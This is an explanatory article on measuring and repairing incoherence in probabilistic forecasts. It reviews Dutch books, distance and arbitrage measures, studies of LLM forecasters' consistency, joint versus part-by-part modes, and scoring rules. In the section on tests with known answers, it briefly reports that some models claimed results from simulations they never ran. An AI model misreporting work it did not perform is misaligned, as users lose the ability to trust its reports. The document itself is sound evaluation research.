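Suppose a forecaster will buy or sell, at its stated probability, a ticket that pays $1 if an event happens. It gives a probability of 0.60 to the budget passing and 0.60 to the budget failing. An opponent sells the forecaster both tickets for $1.20. Exactly one ticket pays, so the forecaster receives $1 and loses $0.20 however the vote goes. If the forecaster had given 0.40 to each outcome, the opponent would have bought both tickets for $0.80 and collected $1.

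A set of bets that loses in every outcome is a Dutch book. The statistician Bruno de Finetti proved that probabilities are coherent if and only if nobody can make a Dutch book against them. If the stated probabilities come from a single distribution, every bet priced at those probabilities has an expected profit of zero under that distribution, so no combination of bets can lose in every outcome.

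The same argument works for nested events. In the earlier example, the forecast was 0.40 for a candidate winning by at least 1% and 0.50 for the candidate winning by at least 5%. The opponent buys the first ticket, sells the second and keeps the $0.10 difference. If the candidate wins by 5% or more, the two payments cancel. If the margin is between 1% and 5%, only the ticket the opponent bought pays, and the opponent gains another dollar.

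The bets show that the stated probabilities are inconsistent, without anyone having to decide which one is wrong. They are useful for this even though language models don't normally take bets and a forecaster could refuse them.

### Measuring the size of a contradiction

The existence of a Dutch book shows that stated probabilities are inconsistent, but not how inconsistent they are. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) notes that the opponent can make the loss as large as they like by multiplying all the stakes by the same number. But giving two opposite events probabilities of 0.60 and 0.41, which add up to 1.01, is a much smaller mistake than giving them 0.60 and 0.60, which add up to 1.20.

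One measure of incoherence is the distance from the stated numbers p to the nearest coherent numbers q:

d(p) = the smallest value of √((p₁ − q₁)² + (p₂ − q₂)² + …) over all coherent q.

For stated probabilities of 0.6 and 0.6, the nearest pair that adds up to 1 is 0.5 and 0.5, so the distance is √(0.1² + 0.1²) ≈ 0.14. Projection replaces the stated probabilities with the nearest coherent ones. Suppose k mutually exclusive outcomes cover every possibility and their stated probabilities add up to S. Projection then subtracts (S − 1)/k from each probability, and the distance is |S − 1|/√k, as long as no probability becomes negative.

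Andrews and Sarkar measure incoherence by the largest profit an opponent can guarantee when total stakes are limited to $1. They show that this profit also equals the distance to the nearest coherent set of numbers, measured by the largest change to any one number. For 0.6 and 0.6, it is 0.10. In one of their examples, a model gave probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833 to two neighbouring ranges for a stock's return, but 0.8167 to the two ranges combined. The combined probability exceeds the sum of the other two by 0.0334, and an opponent who spreads $1 over three bets can guarantee a third of that, about $0.011.

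Both measures treat a gap of 0.10 the same wherever it occurs. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, use a measure that penalises contradictions more when they involve probabilities near 0 or 1. It is the profit that a trader could guarantee against a market whose prices move with each trade. For an event with stated probability p whose opposite has stated probability q, the profit is

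−2 × log(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)).

This measure gives 0.010 when an event and its opposite are assigned probabilities of 0.50 and 0.60, and 0.057 when they are assigned 0.89 and 0.01, although both pairs miss a total of 1 by 0.10. The first pair implies that the chance of the opposite is either 50% or 60%, and the second that it is either 11% or 1%, which is a much larger disagreement for anyone insuring against it.

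### Do less coherent forecasters make worse forecasts?

Paleka and colleagues tested this with 242 questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold and 1,000 questions generated from news articles. The events took place after the models' training data ended, but the researchers already knew the results. They turned the questions into related groups, such as "A", "B" and "A and B", and had each forecaster answer every question separately. The forecasters were versions of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 and o1, with different prompts. The table shows how strongly the forecasters' average violations, by the market measure, correlated with their Brier scores. A positive correlation means less coherent forecasters tended to be less accurate.

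| Check | Forecasting sites | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Limits on "A and B" | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Chain rule | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Law of total probability | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| All ten checks combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The chain-rule check was the best guide to accuracy, while the simplest check correlated with accuracy in the wrong direction on the news questions. When Paleka and colleagues instead compared each violation with the variation expected from random sampling, the combined correlations rose to 0.85 and 0.66, and the correlation for total probability rose to 0.77 on the forecasting sites.

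Some of this correlation is probably because stronger models are better at both tasks. The models' error rates on a general knowledge exam also correlated with their Brier scores, at 0.55 and 0.38, not far below the combined figures in the table. The differences between checks could also be partly chance, because there were only about a dozen forecasters, several of them variants of the same model.

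Andrews and Sarkar tested 15 newer models on stock returns. Each model saw 60 days of a stock's returns and gave probabilities for 14 overlapping events, all based on which of four ranges the next day's return would fall in. They asked each question in a new conversation. Across 100 combinations of stock and date, the guaranteed profit from betting against a model's probabilities averaged 0.002 per dollar staked for GPT-OSS-120B, the most coherent model, and 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Brier scores, which measure accuracy, varied much less, from 0.197 to 0.216. The models' rankings on coherence and accuracy mostly agreed, with a rank correlation of 0.91. However, some models may have seen the actual returns in training, which would distort their accuracy.

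The models differed more clearly in coherence than in accuracy. Of the 105 pairs of models, 101 differed significantly in coherence and only 32 in Brier score. Coherence could therefore help an evaluator distinguish models when few questions have resolved and accuracy scores are still too noisy. However, a hundredfold difference in coherence went with a difference of only about 10% in Brier score.

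Joint questions made GPT-OSS-120B's answers less coherent. When Andrews and Sarkar added 16 questions about pairs of stocks to the questions about individual stocks, the guaranteed profit rose by 0.0024. Adding questions cannot reduce this profit, so they also compared sets of equal size. The model's answers were still less coherent on sets where joint probabilities had to sum to a single-stock probability than on sets without that constraint.

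Coherence also depended on how the questions were asked. Asking all 14 in one prompt almost eliminated the contradictions, presumably because the model could adjust its answers to fit each other. Such a test doesn't show how the model will behave when different users each ask one question. Incoherence increased greatly when the user added a note saying "my gut says the probability is around 70%", and somewhat even when the user mentioned having had coffee that morning.

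These correlations compare whole forecasters. An evaluator may also want to know which individual answers to distrust, and Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested this using the law of total probability. In one problem, a model reads several news sources' reports on whether a factory will close, along with the sources' track records. It estimates the chance of closure directly. In separate conversations, it estimates the chance that one source is careful, and the chance of closure if that source is careful or careless. The correct answers are 0.258 for careful, 0.114 for closure if careful and 0.374 if careless, so the chance of closure is

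0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307.

The residual is the gap between the direct answer and the answer rebuilt this way, measured in log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)). In the last row of the first table, where a forecaster states 0.40 but its other answers imply 0.34, the residual is 0.26. Seven models each answered the same 1,590 prompts. GPT-6.1 Sol had the smallest average residual, at 0.08, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 at 0.12. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 both had 0.26, and Claude Haiku 5.5 had 0.37.

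Within every model, larger residuals went with larger errors (rank correlations of 0.40 to 0.62). The average error of answers with residuals above 0.5 was between 2.2 and 4.8 times that of answers with residuals of 0.1 or less. Potash notes that part of this relationship is inevitable, because two answers that are far apart can't both be close to the truth. But the residual is a useful warning because an evaluator can calculate it without knowing the truth.

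All the models did well when the problem stated every probability and had a simple structure. They did worst when the evidence was verbal and the target was a claim with several linked parts that all had to be true. On those problems, Gemini's average residual was 0.64 and Haiku's was 0.80. The problems were invented and had exact answers, so they don't show how large the residuals would be for real forecasts. But a compound forecast has much the same structure as the problems on which the models did worst.

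### When wording causes the disagreement

A forecaster may give different answers because the wording changed, even if the questions mean the same thing. To separate this from lasting incoherence, Potash asked some of the questions in three wordings. Suppose the residuals for one problem are +0.4, −0.3 and −0.1. They average zero, so the answers are unstable but don't contradict each other in any consistent direction. Residuals of +0.4, +0.3 and +0.2 average 0.3, which suggests a contradiction that rewording won't remove. Over many problems, Potash estimates

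(persistent residual)² = the average of (each problem's mean residual)² − (variance from rewording)/3.

The last term accounts for the third of the noise variance that remains after averaging three noisy answers. GLM and Gemini had the same average residual, but GLM's persistent residual was 0.11, too small to distinguish from zero, while Gemini's was 0.28. Averaging answers to several wordings should therefore improve GLM's coherence more than Gemini's.

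Repeating the identical question may not reveal this problem. In the stock-market test, GPT-OSS-120B gave the same answer in all five runs 95% of the time, so averaging the runs hardly reduced its incoherence. Random sampling therefore wasn't the main cause of the incoherence, but the wording could have been.

*Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) examined Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text. Each test text had exactly one of three possible labels, X, Y or Z. Jev's probabilities for "the label is X" and "the label is not X" should sum to 1, but the sum was off by 0.064 on average, about five times what Jev's variation between identical requests would explain. However, its probabilities for "not X" and "either Y or Z", which describe the same event, also differed by 0.060, so wording could account for much of the apparent failure to sum to 1.

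Their test also found a consistent bias. Exactly one of the three labels applied to each text, so their probabilities should have added up to 1. Jev's separate estimates added up to 1.14 on average, and to more than 1 for 159 of the 160 texts. This showed that Jev was overestimating the probabilities of single labels, without anyone having to look up the correct labels.

Changing how a model's probabilities are read can reverse the direction of the error. Li and colleagues found that the probabilities the open model Qwen3.8-27B gave to a statement and its negation added up to an average of 0.74 when read from the probabilities of its first token, and 1.05 when the model wrote them out. An evaluator should test whichever kind of probability the user will receive.

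Some disagreements between probabilities come from how the questions are interpreted. Joy (2026), in *Do System One Decisions Add Up?*, had Jev sort customer requests into 150 specific types, first directly and then through ten broad categories. For a request to pay an electricity bill, Jev gave the correct type, "pay bill", a probability of 1. But the dataset lists that type under "banking", which Jev gave a probability of 0 because it gave a higher probability to "utility". Multiplying the probabilities along the branch gave "pay bill" a probability of 0. Jev probably interpreted the request correctly but grouped the types differently from the dataset.

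### Repairing an incoherent forecast

Projection always improves the total Brier score for the group of questions. With 0.60 for passing and 0.60 for failing, the squared errors add up to 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52, whichever happens. After projection to 0.50 and 0.50, they add up to 0.50.

This works because the actual result, written as ones and zeros, is also a coherent set of numbers. The coherent sets form a convex region, so a straight line between any two of them stays inside the region. Moving an incoherent forecast to the nearest point in the region therefore brings it closer to every point there, including the result. The sum of squared errors falls by at least d², which here is 0.14² ≈ 0.02.

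*Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (2007) proves a more general result. For any incoherent forecast, some coherent forecast scores better in every possible outcome, and no forecast beats a coherent one in this way. According to *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules* (Pruss, 2021), the original result requires finitely many outcomes and a score that is strictly proper, continuous and a sum over the separate events. Under the Brier score, the better forecast is the coherent one nearest to the incoherent forecast in ordinary distance, but other scores can require a different correction.

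However, the guarantee applies only to the total error. The forecaster from the start gave 0.60 to the budget passing, 0.32 to it passing with yields down and 0.40 to it passing with yields up. The last two can't add up to more than the first, so projection changes the three numbers to 0.64, 0.28 and 0.36. The first two were correct and are now wrong, while the third, which should be 0, has barely improved. The total error is smaller, but the forecast is worse for anyone who cared only about the vote.

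Projection also treats all the numbers as equally reliable. A forecaster that gives 0.60 for both passing and failing has in effect given two estimates of the chance of passing, 0.60 and 0.40. Projection takes their midpoint, 0.50, which is sensible and halves the error variance if their errors are independent and equally large on average. If the second estimate instead has four times the error variance of the first, the best weights are 0.8 and 0.2, which give 0.56.

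The choice of repair can matter a lot when the contradiction is large. The four specialists' probabilities for kinds of AI startup added up to 2.50, including 0.39 for infrastructure. Projection, which here subtracts the same amount from each probability, reduces the 0.39 to 0.015, while dividing by the total reduces it to 0.156. Subtraction suits specialists who all overestimate by the same amount, and division suits specialists who all overestimate by the same factor, but the four probabilities don't show which is true.

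The rebuilt answer is more accurate than the direct one for some models and less accurate for others. In Potash's test, when the two differed by more than 0.5 in log-odds, the rebuilt answer was closer to the truth 64% of the time for Gemini but only 28% of the time for Haiku. On the customer requests, rebuilding the probabilities through categories lowered Jev's accuracy from 91.0% to 68.1%. Joy found that the same procedure raised the accuracy of Laya, a small open model, from 23.1% to 44.4%.

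Yuan and colleagues compared their trained model, which takes the reasoning behind each forecast as input, with several other repairs on 1,587 questions. In the table, negative numbers are improvements, and the last column covers groups of probabilities that should add up to 1.

| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in sum violations |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model, full method | −9.3% | −86% |
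| Same, without a reward for consistency | −9.7% | −52% |
| Same, but reading ten forecasts of one question instead of related questions | −8.9% | −58% |
| Average of ten forecasts | −6.6% | −42% |
| Projection | −2.8% | −100% |
| GPT-5.1, told to make the numbers consistent | +4.0% | −100% |

The two methods that removed every contradiction did the least for accuracy, and one of them made it worse. Projection's guarantee didn't apply to the Brier score in the table, because the guarantee covers the whole group of about seven related questions and the score covers only the original question in each group.

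The table also suggests that coherence wasn't the main reason for the trained model's better accuracy. Removing either the reward for consistency or the related questions left accuracy about the same. As noted earlier, most of the improvement disappeared when the model couldn't see the reasoning behind the forecasts. A developer who wants accurate forecasts of single events could therefore skip the related questions, but they are worth including if users will combine the forecasts.

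Paleka and colleagues got a similar result with a simpler repair. Their program took GPT-4o-mini's forecast, generated related questions and adjusted the answers so that a trader couldn't profit from inconsistencies between them. The forecasts became more consistent on the checks used for the repair, but didn't reliably improve on other checks or in accuracy.

### Coherent forecasts that are wrong

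A forecaster that always answers 50% passes the check on opposites and the law of total probability, although it has no information. It fails the chain rule because 0.5 × 0.5 isn't 0.5, so using several kinds of check makes it harder to pass this way. But even the complete linear program can't detect probabilities that fit together but are wrong.

For compound events, the most important error of this kind is a wrong assumption about dependence. In the earlier example, multiplying the correct marginal probabilities for the vote and for yields gives the impossible outcome "passes, rise" a probability of 0.24. This forecast satisfies all four checks, and its distance to the nearest coherent forecast is zero. The checks would detect the error only if the evaluator already knew that the combination was impossible and added that as a rule.

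Usually there is no such rule. For the hospital's two power lines, either 0.01 or 0.08 would be a coherent probability that both lines fail, but only 0.08 would justify renting a generator.

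## Testing a forecast that names one outcome

The budget forecast "passes, yields rise" correctly lists the most likely outcome of each part, but the two outcomes cannot happen together. An evaluator therefore has to check whether the user asked for the most likely outcome of each part or the most likely joint outcome, and which one the system gave. If the prompt was "What will happen to the budget and to bond yields?", both readings are fair and the prompt is at fault. Gneiting's advice to name the wanted quantity in the request applies here too.

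Survey questions can leave it unclear which kind of forecast people should give. The New York Federal Reserve asks people what they believe their annual earnings will be in four months. Dimitriadis, Patton and Schmidt (2019), in *Testing Forecast Rationality for Measures of Central Tendency*, point out that a reasonable person could answer with the mean, the median or the most likely value.

Forecasters can avoid the confusion by labelling their answers. *Predicting the 2026 FIFA World Cup with Sufficient Dimension Reduction* (2026) describes its predicted knockout bracket as "one representative knockout path" that depends on the predicted group results. It refers readers to a separate table for the overall ranking of teams. Language models seldom add such a label unless asked, so an evaluator needs to test which kind of answer they give.

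### A test procedure

The evaluator asks these questions, each in a new conversation and several times:

1. What is the most likely result of the vote? (And, separately, what is the most likely move in yields?)
2. Which complete combination of the two is most likely?
3. How likely is each combination, and each result of each part?
4. Question 2 again, with yields before the vote.
5. Question 2 once at temperature 0, and then a few hundred times at temperature 1.

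A model whose probabilities match the budget table, and which reports them correctly, would answer "passes" and "rise" to question 1 and "fails, rise" to question 2, in either order. So a difference between the answers to questions 1 and 2 isn't a fault in itself. The table shows which results do suggest a fault.

| Result | Fault it suggests | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|
| The model names "passes, rise" as the most likely combination | It combined the most likely result of each part | It doesn't know the combination is impossible, or it misread the question |
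| It names "passes, fall", but its own probabilities favour "fails, rise" | It chose the vote first and then fitted yields to it | Its beliefs vary between conversations, or the two probabilities are almost equal |
| Its answer changes when the parts change places | It chooses greedily, one part at a time | Random variation, a near tie, or a preference for whatever the prompt lists first |
| Its answer at temperature 0 differs from its most common sampled answer | Greedy decoding missed the mode | Too few samples, or several wordings of one outcome |
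| Nearly all samples name one combination, to which the model gives a probability of 0.40 | Training has narrowed its answers | The prompt asked for a best guess, and the model gave the same one each time |

Follow-up questions can distinguish some of these causes. If the model names "passes, rise" but gives that combination a probability of 0, its probability is correct, since the combination is impossible, but it reported the wrong outcome. A probability of 0.24 suggests that it multiplied the separate probabilities of the two parts.

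To check whether greedy choice is why the order affects the answer, the evaluator can also reorder two unrelated parts, such as the budget vote and a football match. Greedy choice gives the same answer in either order when the parts are independent. If the answer still changes, the cause is probably the prompt's layout or random variation.

An impossible answer can also come from missing facts. In March 2026, ClickOrlando (2026) asked ChatGPT to predict the US college basketball tournament, a knockout competition. ChatGPT had Duke beating UConn in the last eight, then UConn beating Duke in the last four. It may have guessed each game separately, but it also put 16 wrong teams in one of the four regions, so it may not have known who could play whom. Axios' *AI is ready to help you fill out your March Madness bracket* (2026) reports that all the major chatbots could complete a bracket that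 month when given it as a PDF. The evaluator should therefore supply the rules of the event before attributing an impossible answer to the kind of forecast the model chose to report.

A forecast that names a possible outcome may not show whether it gives the most likely joint outcome or the most likely outcome of each part. According to Axios' *Getting AI to pick your March Madness bracket* (2025), ChatGPT's first men's bracket the year before had the favourite winning every game. If the games are roughly independent, that bracket is both the most likely bracket and the list of favourites.

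Separate conversations are important because asking everything together can hide contradictions. *From Prompts to Posteriors* tested three models on 30 sets of related questions about future events. In separate conversations, most models broke most of the probability rules tested more than half the time. In a single conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro broke a rule in 10% of the sets and Gemma 4 31B in one set. The evaluator can therefore ask all the questions again in one conversation. If the contradictions disappear, the model can tell the reports apart and its separate answers came from inconsistent beliefs. The wording should otherwise stay the same, because Andrews and Sarkar found that irrelevant details can also affect coherence.

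Agreement between the greedy answer and the samples doesn't rule out a fault. In the budget example, greedy decoding happens to find the joint mode when yields come first. A narrowly trained model's greedy answer will also match its samples almost every time, whatever probabilities it reports.

### From "probably" and "probably" to "probably both"

A model may also combine likely parts because it wrongly infers that the combination is likely too. In the earlier example of two firms bidding for a contract, each firm will probably lose (51%), but there is only a 2% chance that both lose. Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, tested 29 models for this mistake. They told the models that one person will probably be at a party and that another probably will too, then asked whether it follows that both probably will (it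 does not).

On average, the models rejected the inference 52% of the time. When the prompts described one person doing two things instead of two people doing one thing, the average fell to 39%. Claude Opus 4.7 rejected it at least 99% of the time in both versions, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 96% to 56%.

A model can score well on this test by answering "no" to everything, so the evaluator should also include the valid reverse inference, from "both people will probably come" to "each of them will probably come." GPT-5.4-mini rejected about 95% of the invalid inferences, but it accepted the valid one only 23% of the time when the question was about the first person and 66% when it was about the second. Hasan and colleagues switched off reasoning wherever they could, so these figures probably understate how well the same models can do with reasoning on.

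### What accuracy over many questions reveals

An evaluator who can't question the model may still be able to infer from its past forecasts which kind of answer it gives. The table shows how often each kind would be right over many questions like the budget example.

| Answer | Vote right | Yields right | Parts right on average | Both right | Neither right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part-by-part modes (passes, rise) | 60% | 40% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
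| Joint mode (fails, rise) | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% | 60% |
| Greedy, vote first (passes, fall) | 60% | 32% | 46% | 32% | 40% |
| One random sample from the table | 52% | 34% | 43% | 34% | 48% |

The part-by-part modes are the easiest to recognise. A forecaster that named the joint mode would have only a 0.6% chance (0.6¹⁰) of getting no complete combination right in ten questions, and a greedy forecaster would have about a 2% chance. Telling the joint mode from the greedy answer takes more questions, because the 8-point gap in complete combinations equals two standard errors only after about 150. The 20-point gap on the vote equals two standard errors after about 24, so the evaluator should look at each part's accuracy as well as the average.

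Real questions have different probabilities, which the evaluator doesn't know, so the evaluator can't check the answers against one fixed table. But the evaluator can compare a model's answers to question 1 with its answers to question 2. If the model knows the probabilities and answers both questions correctly, its combinations should be completely right more often than its lists, and its lists should get more parts right. If the two sets of answers are almost identical, either the model gives the same report to both questions or the two modes agree on most of these events.

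Dimitriadis and colleagues tested whether forecasts of single numbers were consistent with means, medians or modes. If people report their means, their errors should average zero and be unrelated to anything they knew at the time. If they report medians, the result should be above the forecast as often as below it. The mode needed a new test, which measures how well the forecasts match the values where results are most concentrated. Nearly 4,000 forecasts of personal income were inconsistent with means and medians but consistent with modes. Forecasts of US economic growth by Federal Reserve staff were consistent only with means. For a simple forecast of the dollar–euro exchange rate, the researchers couldn't rule out any of the three. When a distribution is symmetric with one peak, its mean, median and mode are the same, and no amount of data can show which one a forecaster reported. Similarly,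 when the joint mode of a compound event matches the modes of its parts, data can't show which of the two a forecaster reported.

Even a large tournament may provide too few results to tell forecasters apart. *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026) compared four AI agents on all 104 matches. Their accuracy in the 72 group matches ranged from 62.5% to 66.7%, a difference of three matches, and all four were right about 23 of the 32 knockout matches. With 72 matches, the standard error of each accuracy figure is about 5.6 percentage points, so gaps as small as those between some rows of the table would be undetectable.

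In *AI World Cup 2026*, Shianifar and Faiud (2026) had ten AI assistants each forecast the whole tournament before it began. Claude Sonnet 4.6 predicted the most group-match outcomes correctly (63.89%) but came sixth overall. The assistants' total scores were almost uncorrelated with their group-match points (0.055) and very strongly correlated with their knockout points (0.986). Predicting separate matches well didn't guarantee a good bracket, but this doesn't show that any assistant was reporting the wrong mode. The study covered only one tournament, and the ranking depended heavily on how many points the knockout rounds were worth.

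Results that share a cause provide less evidence than the same number of independent results. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives an example in which one hidden coin toss decides whether every later toss has a two-thirds or a one-third chance of heads. Someone who always calls heads has a 50% chance of being right on each toss, but will end up being right about 67% or about 33% of the time, even after thousands of tosses. An evaluator who wants to recognise a signature therefore needs many events with separate causes, and 35 Senate races on the same night may provide little more evidence than one.

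### Tests with known answers

After a real event, the evaluator sees one result but not the true probabilities. If the model forecast "passes, fall" and the budget failed, the model may have used the wrong probabilities, reported the wrong outcome given those probabilities, or made a correct forecast before a less likely outcome occurred. A test that supplies the distribution removes this doubt, because the evaluator knows the correct joint mode in advance.

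*Reasoning Under Uncertainty* (Pournemat, Rezaei and colleagues, 2025) gave six models counts of how often each combination of several variables' values had occurred. In one task, the models had to find the most likely combination (the joint mode), and in another, the most likely value of one variable given the value of another. The number of possible combinations ranged from 12 to 54, and each task had 100 prompts at each size.

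| Model | Joint mode, 12 | Joint mode, 27 | Joint mode, 36 | Joint mode, 54 | Conditional mode, 12 | Conditional mode, 54 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59% | 57% | 35% | 21% | 83% | 62% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 93% | 83% | 81% | 65% | 69% | 60% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 95% | 93% | 91% | 86% | 93% | 83% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 97% | 100% | 95% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 99% | 98% | 98% | 80% | 99% | 88% |
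| GPT-4.1-mini | 100% | 100% | 99% | 96% | 100% | 100% |

The stronger models could nearly always find the joint mode, which here was the row with the highest count. This task isn't directly comparable to finding the conditional mode, which requires adding up several rows but has only a few possible answers, so guessing succeeds more often.

Some of the errors had little to do with understanding modes. When Pournemat and colleagues replaced the counts with a raw list of observations, GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy on the joint mode fell to 87% with 12 combinations and 28% with 54. Letting it write code to count the observations brought its accuracy back to 100% and 97%. Giving Llama 3.1 8B one worked example raised its accuracy from 21% to 88% with 54 combinations.

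Models in the study weren't asked for the most likely value of each variable overall, so the results don't show whether models confuse those values with the most likely combination. One of the published prompts could easily be used to test this. It has 60 observations of X (A or B), Y (C or D) and Z (E, F or G). The most common combination is (A, D, E), with 10 observations, but C is more common than D overall, by 31 to 29, so a list of each variable's most common value would contain C, not D. A model that chose greedily, starting with Y, would give a third answer, (B, C, F), which has 8 observations.

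Newer models have taken similar tests, though not of the joint mode. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, showed models past cases with up to five yes/no features and asked how likely a new case was to be a "yes". In separate prompts, they asked for a decision under nine different sets of costs. They then split the extra loss from a bad decision into two parts:

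total regret = loss from wrong beliefs + loss from not acting on those beliefs.

In the budget example, naming "passes, fall" has a regret of 0.08 if the reader needs the whole combination to be right. If the model gives the highest probability to "fails, rise", all of that regret comes from its choice of which outcome to report. If it gives the highest probability to "passes, fall", all of the regret comes from its probabilities, and a better prompt for the joint mode wouldn't help.

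With at most one feature, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 made no errors that led to losses when they reasoned first. With five features, Gemini's and Claude's losses came mainly from wrong beliefs. Without reasoning, GPT-5.5 often failed to act on its stated beliefs even in the simplest cases. When Sun and colleagues gave it the probabilities directly, its decisions still matched them only 87% to 90% of the time, whereas with reasoning it chose reliably. Evaluators should therefore test a model with the reasoning setting its users will have.

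A model can also name the most likely outcome and still have the wrong distribution. *From Prompts to Posteriors* gave models an invented world with eight classes of protein and all the probabilities needed to infer a protein's class from experiments. Without reasoning, recent models often picked the most likely class but gave it far too much or too little probability. With reasoning, they came close to the exact answer. In a harder version that required simulation, models without access to code reported results from simulations they never ran. Anyone who asks a model to "simulate" the budget 1,000 times therefore has reason to check that it ran a program.

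All of these tests give the model the evidence it needs to calculate the answer. They show whether it can turn known probabilities into the right report, but a real forecaster must first work out the probabilities. An evaluator can make the test more like real forecasting by giving the model invented counts of past budget votes and yield moves, in the same proportions as the table. Suppose the model answers "fails, rise" there but "passes, fall" for a real budget, even though its own probabilities for that budget favour failure. Then it can find a joint mode but doesn't do so when it forecasts. Familiar names can affect the answer, so the evaluator should choose labels carefully. In Pournemat and colleagues' tests, replacing letters with names of fruits, countries or universities hardly affected GPT-4.1-mini, but it sharply reduced Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy in some categories.

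## Scoring compound forecasts after the outcome is known

Once parliament has voted and the bond market has closed, an evaluator can score the budget forecasts against the result. But separate scores for the vote and for yields can't show whether a forecaster understood how the two are connected. Suppose one forecaster reports the true budget table and another multiplies that table's marginal probabilities, as if the vote and yields were independent. Both forecasters give the same marginal probabilities, so they get identical scores on each part, however many budgets the evaluator collects.

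To tell them apart, the evaluator has to score the complete combination. The log score, or log loss, is −log q(y), where q(y) is the probability that the forecaster gave to the joint outcome that happened. The joint Brier score treats every combination as one option and adds up the squared errors:

(q(h₁) − o₁)² + (q(h₂) − o₂)² + …,

where o is 1 for the combination that happened and 0 for the others. Both scores are proper, and lower is better. The table gives their expected values, with log losses in nats (the unit for natural logarithms).

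| | True table | Multiplied marginals | Even spread over all six combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote, log loss | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Yields, log loss | 1.09 | 1.09 | 1.10 |
| Complete combination, log loss | 1.09 | 1.76 | 1.79 |
| Vote, Brier score | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Yields, Brier score | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Complete combination, Brier score | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.83 |

On complete combinations, the forecaster who multiplies does hardly better than one who knows nothing, although all its marginal probabilities are right.

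The gap of 0.67 nats between the true table and the multiplied one is the mutual information between the vote and yields, which measures how much learning one part tells a reader about the other. It is the average of

log(P(vote and yields) / (P(vote) × P(yields)))

over the joint outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Here it equals the entire uncertainty about the vote, because anyone who sees how yields moved knows whether the budget passed. If the parts were independent, the gap would be zero and multiplying would cost nothing.

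The true table gets the lower log loss whichever of the three outcomes happens, so even one budget is evidence for it. Weaker dependence between the parts takes much longer to detect. If the published forecast for control of Congress was right, multiplying its marginals would add only 0.11 nats to the log loss on average, and the gap would reach two standard errors after about 60 elections, or 120 years at one election every two years.

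### When many combinations are possible

The ten-step project has 1,024 possible outcomes. One forecaster correctly gives each step an 80% chance of going as expected, and another gives each step 50%. Their expected joint Brier scores are 0.979 and 0.999, and their expected log losses are 5.00 and 6.93. The Brier scores are close because any forecast that gives every outcome a small probability scores near 1. The log loss gap reaches two standard errors after about four projects, and the Brier gap after about 40.

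Brier scores also aren't comparable between questions with different numbers of options. An even spread scores 0.50 with two options and 0.83 with six. *Evolving with Open Worlds* (2026), which compares forecasting systems, therefore divides each score by 1 − 1/K, where K is the number of options, so that an even spread always scores 1. This makes scores easier to average but doesn't help the Brier score distinguish between two widely spread forecasts.

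The log score is infinite if the forecaster gave the actual outcome a probability of zero. That is a fair penalty for someone who called the outcome impossible, but not for someone who submitted a file of sampled scenarios, which may not include every possible outcome. With 34 billion possible Senate maps, the sample would probably miss the actual one. One solution is to ask for the probability of each result given the earlier ones. The log losses of these answers add up to the joint log loss, so 35 probabilities are enough to score a Senate map. If the evaluator asks for them after the election, the model must have no access to the results.

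### Scores for numerical parts

When the parts are numbers, such as yields on several bonds, forecasters usually submit a set of scenarios instead of a formula for the joint distribution. As *Evaluating forecasts for high-impact events using transformed kernel scores* (2022) explains, evaluators then tend to use the energy score or the variogram score, because they can compute both from the scenarios alone.

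If y is the list of actual values and the x's are the scenarios, the energy score is

(average distance from y to a scenario) − ½ × (average distance between two scenarios).

A forecast scores well if its scenarios are close to what happened. The subtracted term stops a forecaster from improving the score by making all the scenarios the same when the outcome is uncertain.

The variogram score looks at the differences between parts. For each pair of parts a and b, it calculates

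(|y_a − y_b|^p − the average of |x_a − x_b|^p over the scenarios)²

and adds up the results, with p often set to 0.5.

Suppose two bond yields always move together and are equally likely to rise or fall by 0.1 percentage points each. The table shows the expected scores for three forecasts, with yields measured in units of 0.1 percentage points.

| Forecast | Energy score | Variogram score |
|---|---|---|
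| Correct | 0.71 | 0 |
| Right chances for each yield, but independent | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Yields move together, but both are 0.1 points too high | 1.41 | 0 |

The variogram score can't detect an error that shifts every part by the same amount, as *Proper Scoring Rules for Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts based on Aggregation and Transformation* (2024) also notes. The energy score detects the shift easily, but it detects the missing link in this example only because the link is perfect. For two normally distributed quantities with a correlation of 0.5, treating them as independent raises the expected energy score by just 0.9%, compared with about 20% for the variogram score.

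Published comparisons mostly agree that the energy score is weak at distinguishing between forecasts. *Multivariate Forecasting Evaluation* (2019) reproduced an earlier finding by Pinson and Tastu that the energy score is not very sensitive to wrong correlations. In tests on financial data, *Evaluating the Discrimination Ability of Proper Multivariate Scoring Rules* (2021) found that the energy score was generally the worst of four scores at telling models apart. The variogram score with p = 0.5 failed least often to identify the correct model. With p = 2, it sometimes separated models strongly but often gave the wrong model the better score. The paper recommends using several scores.

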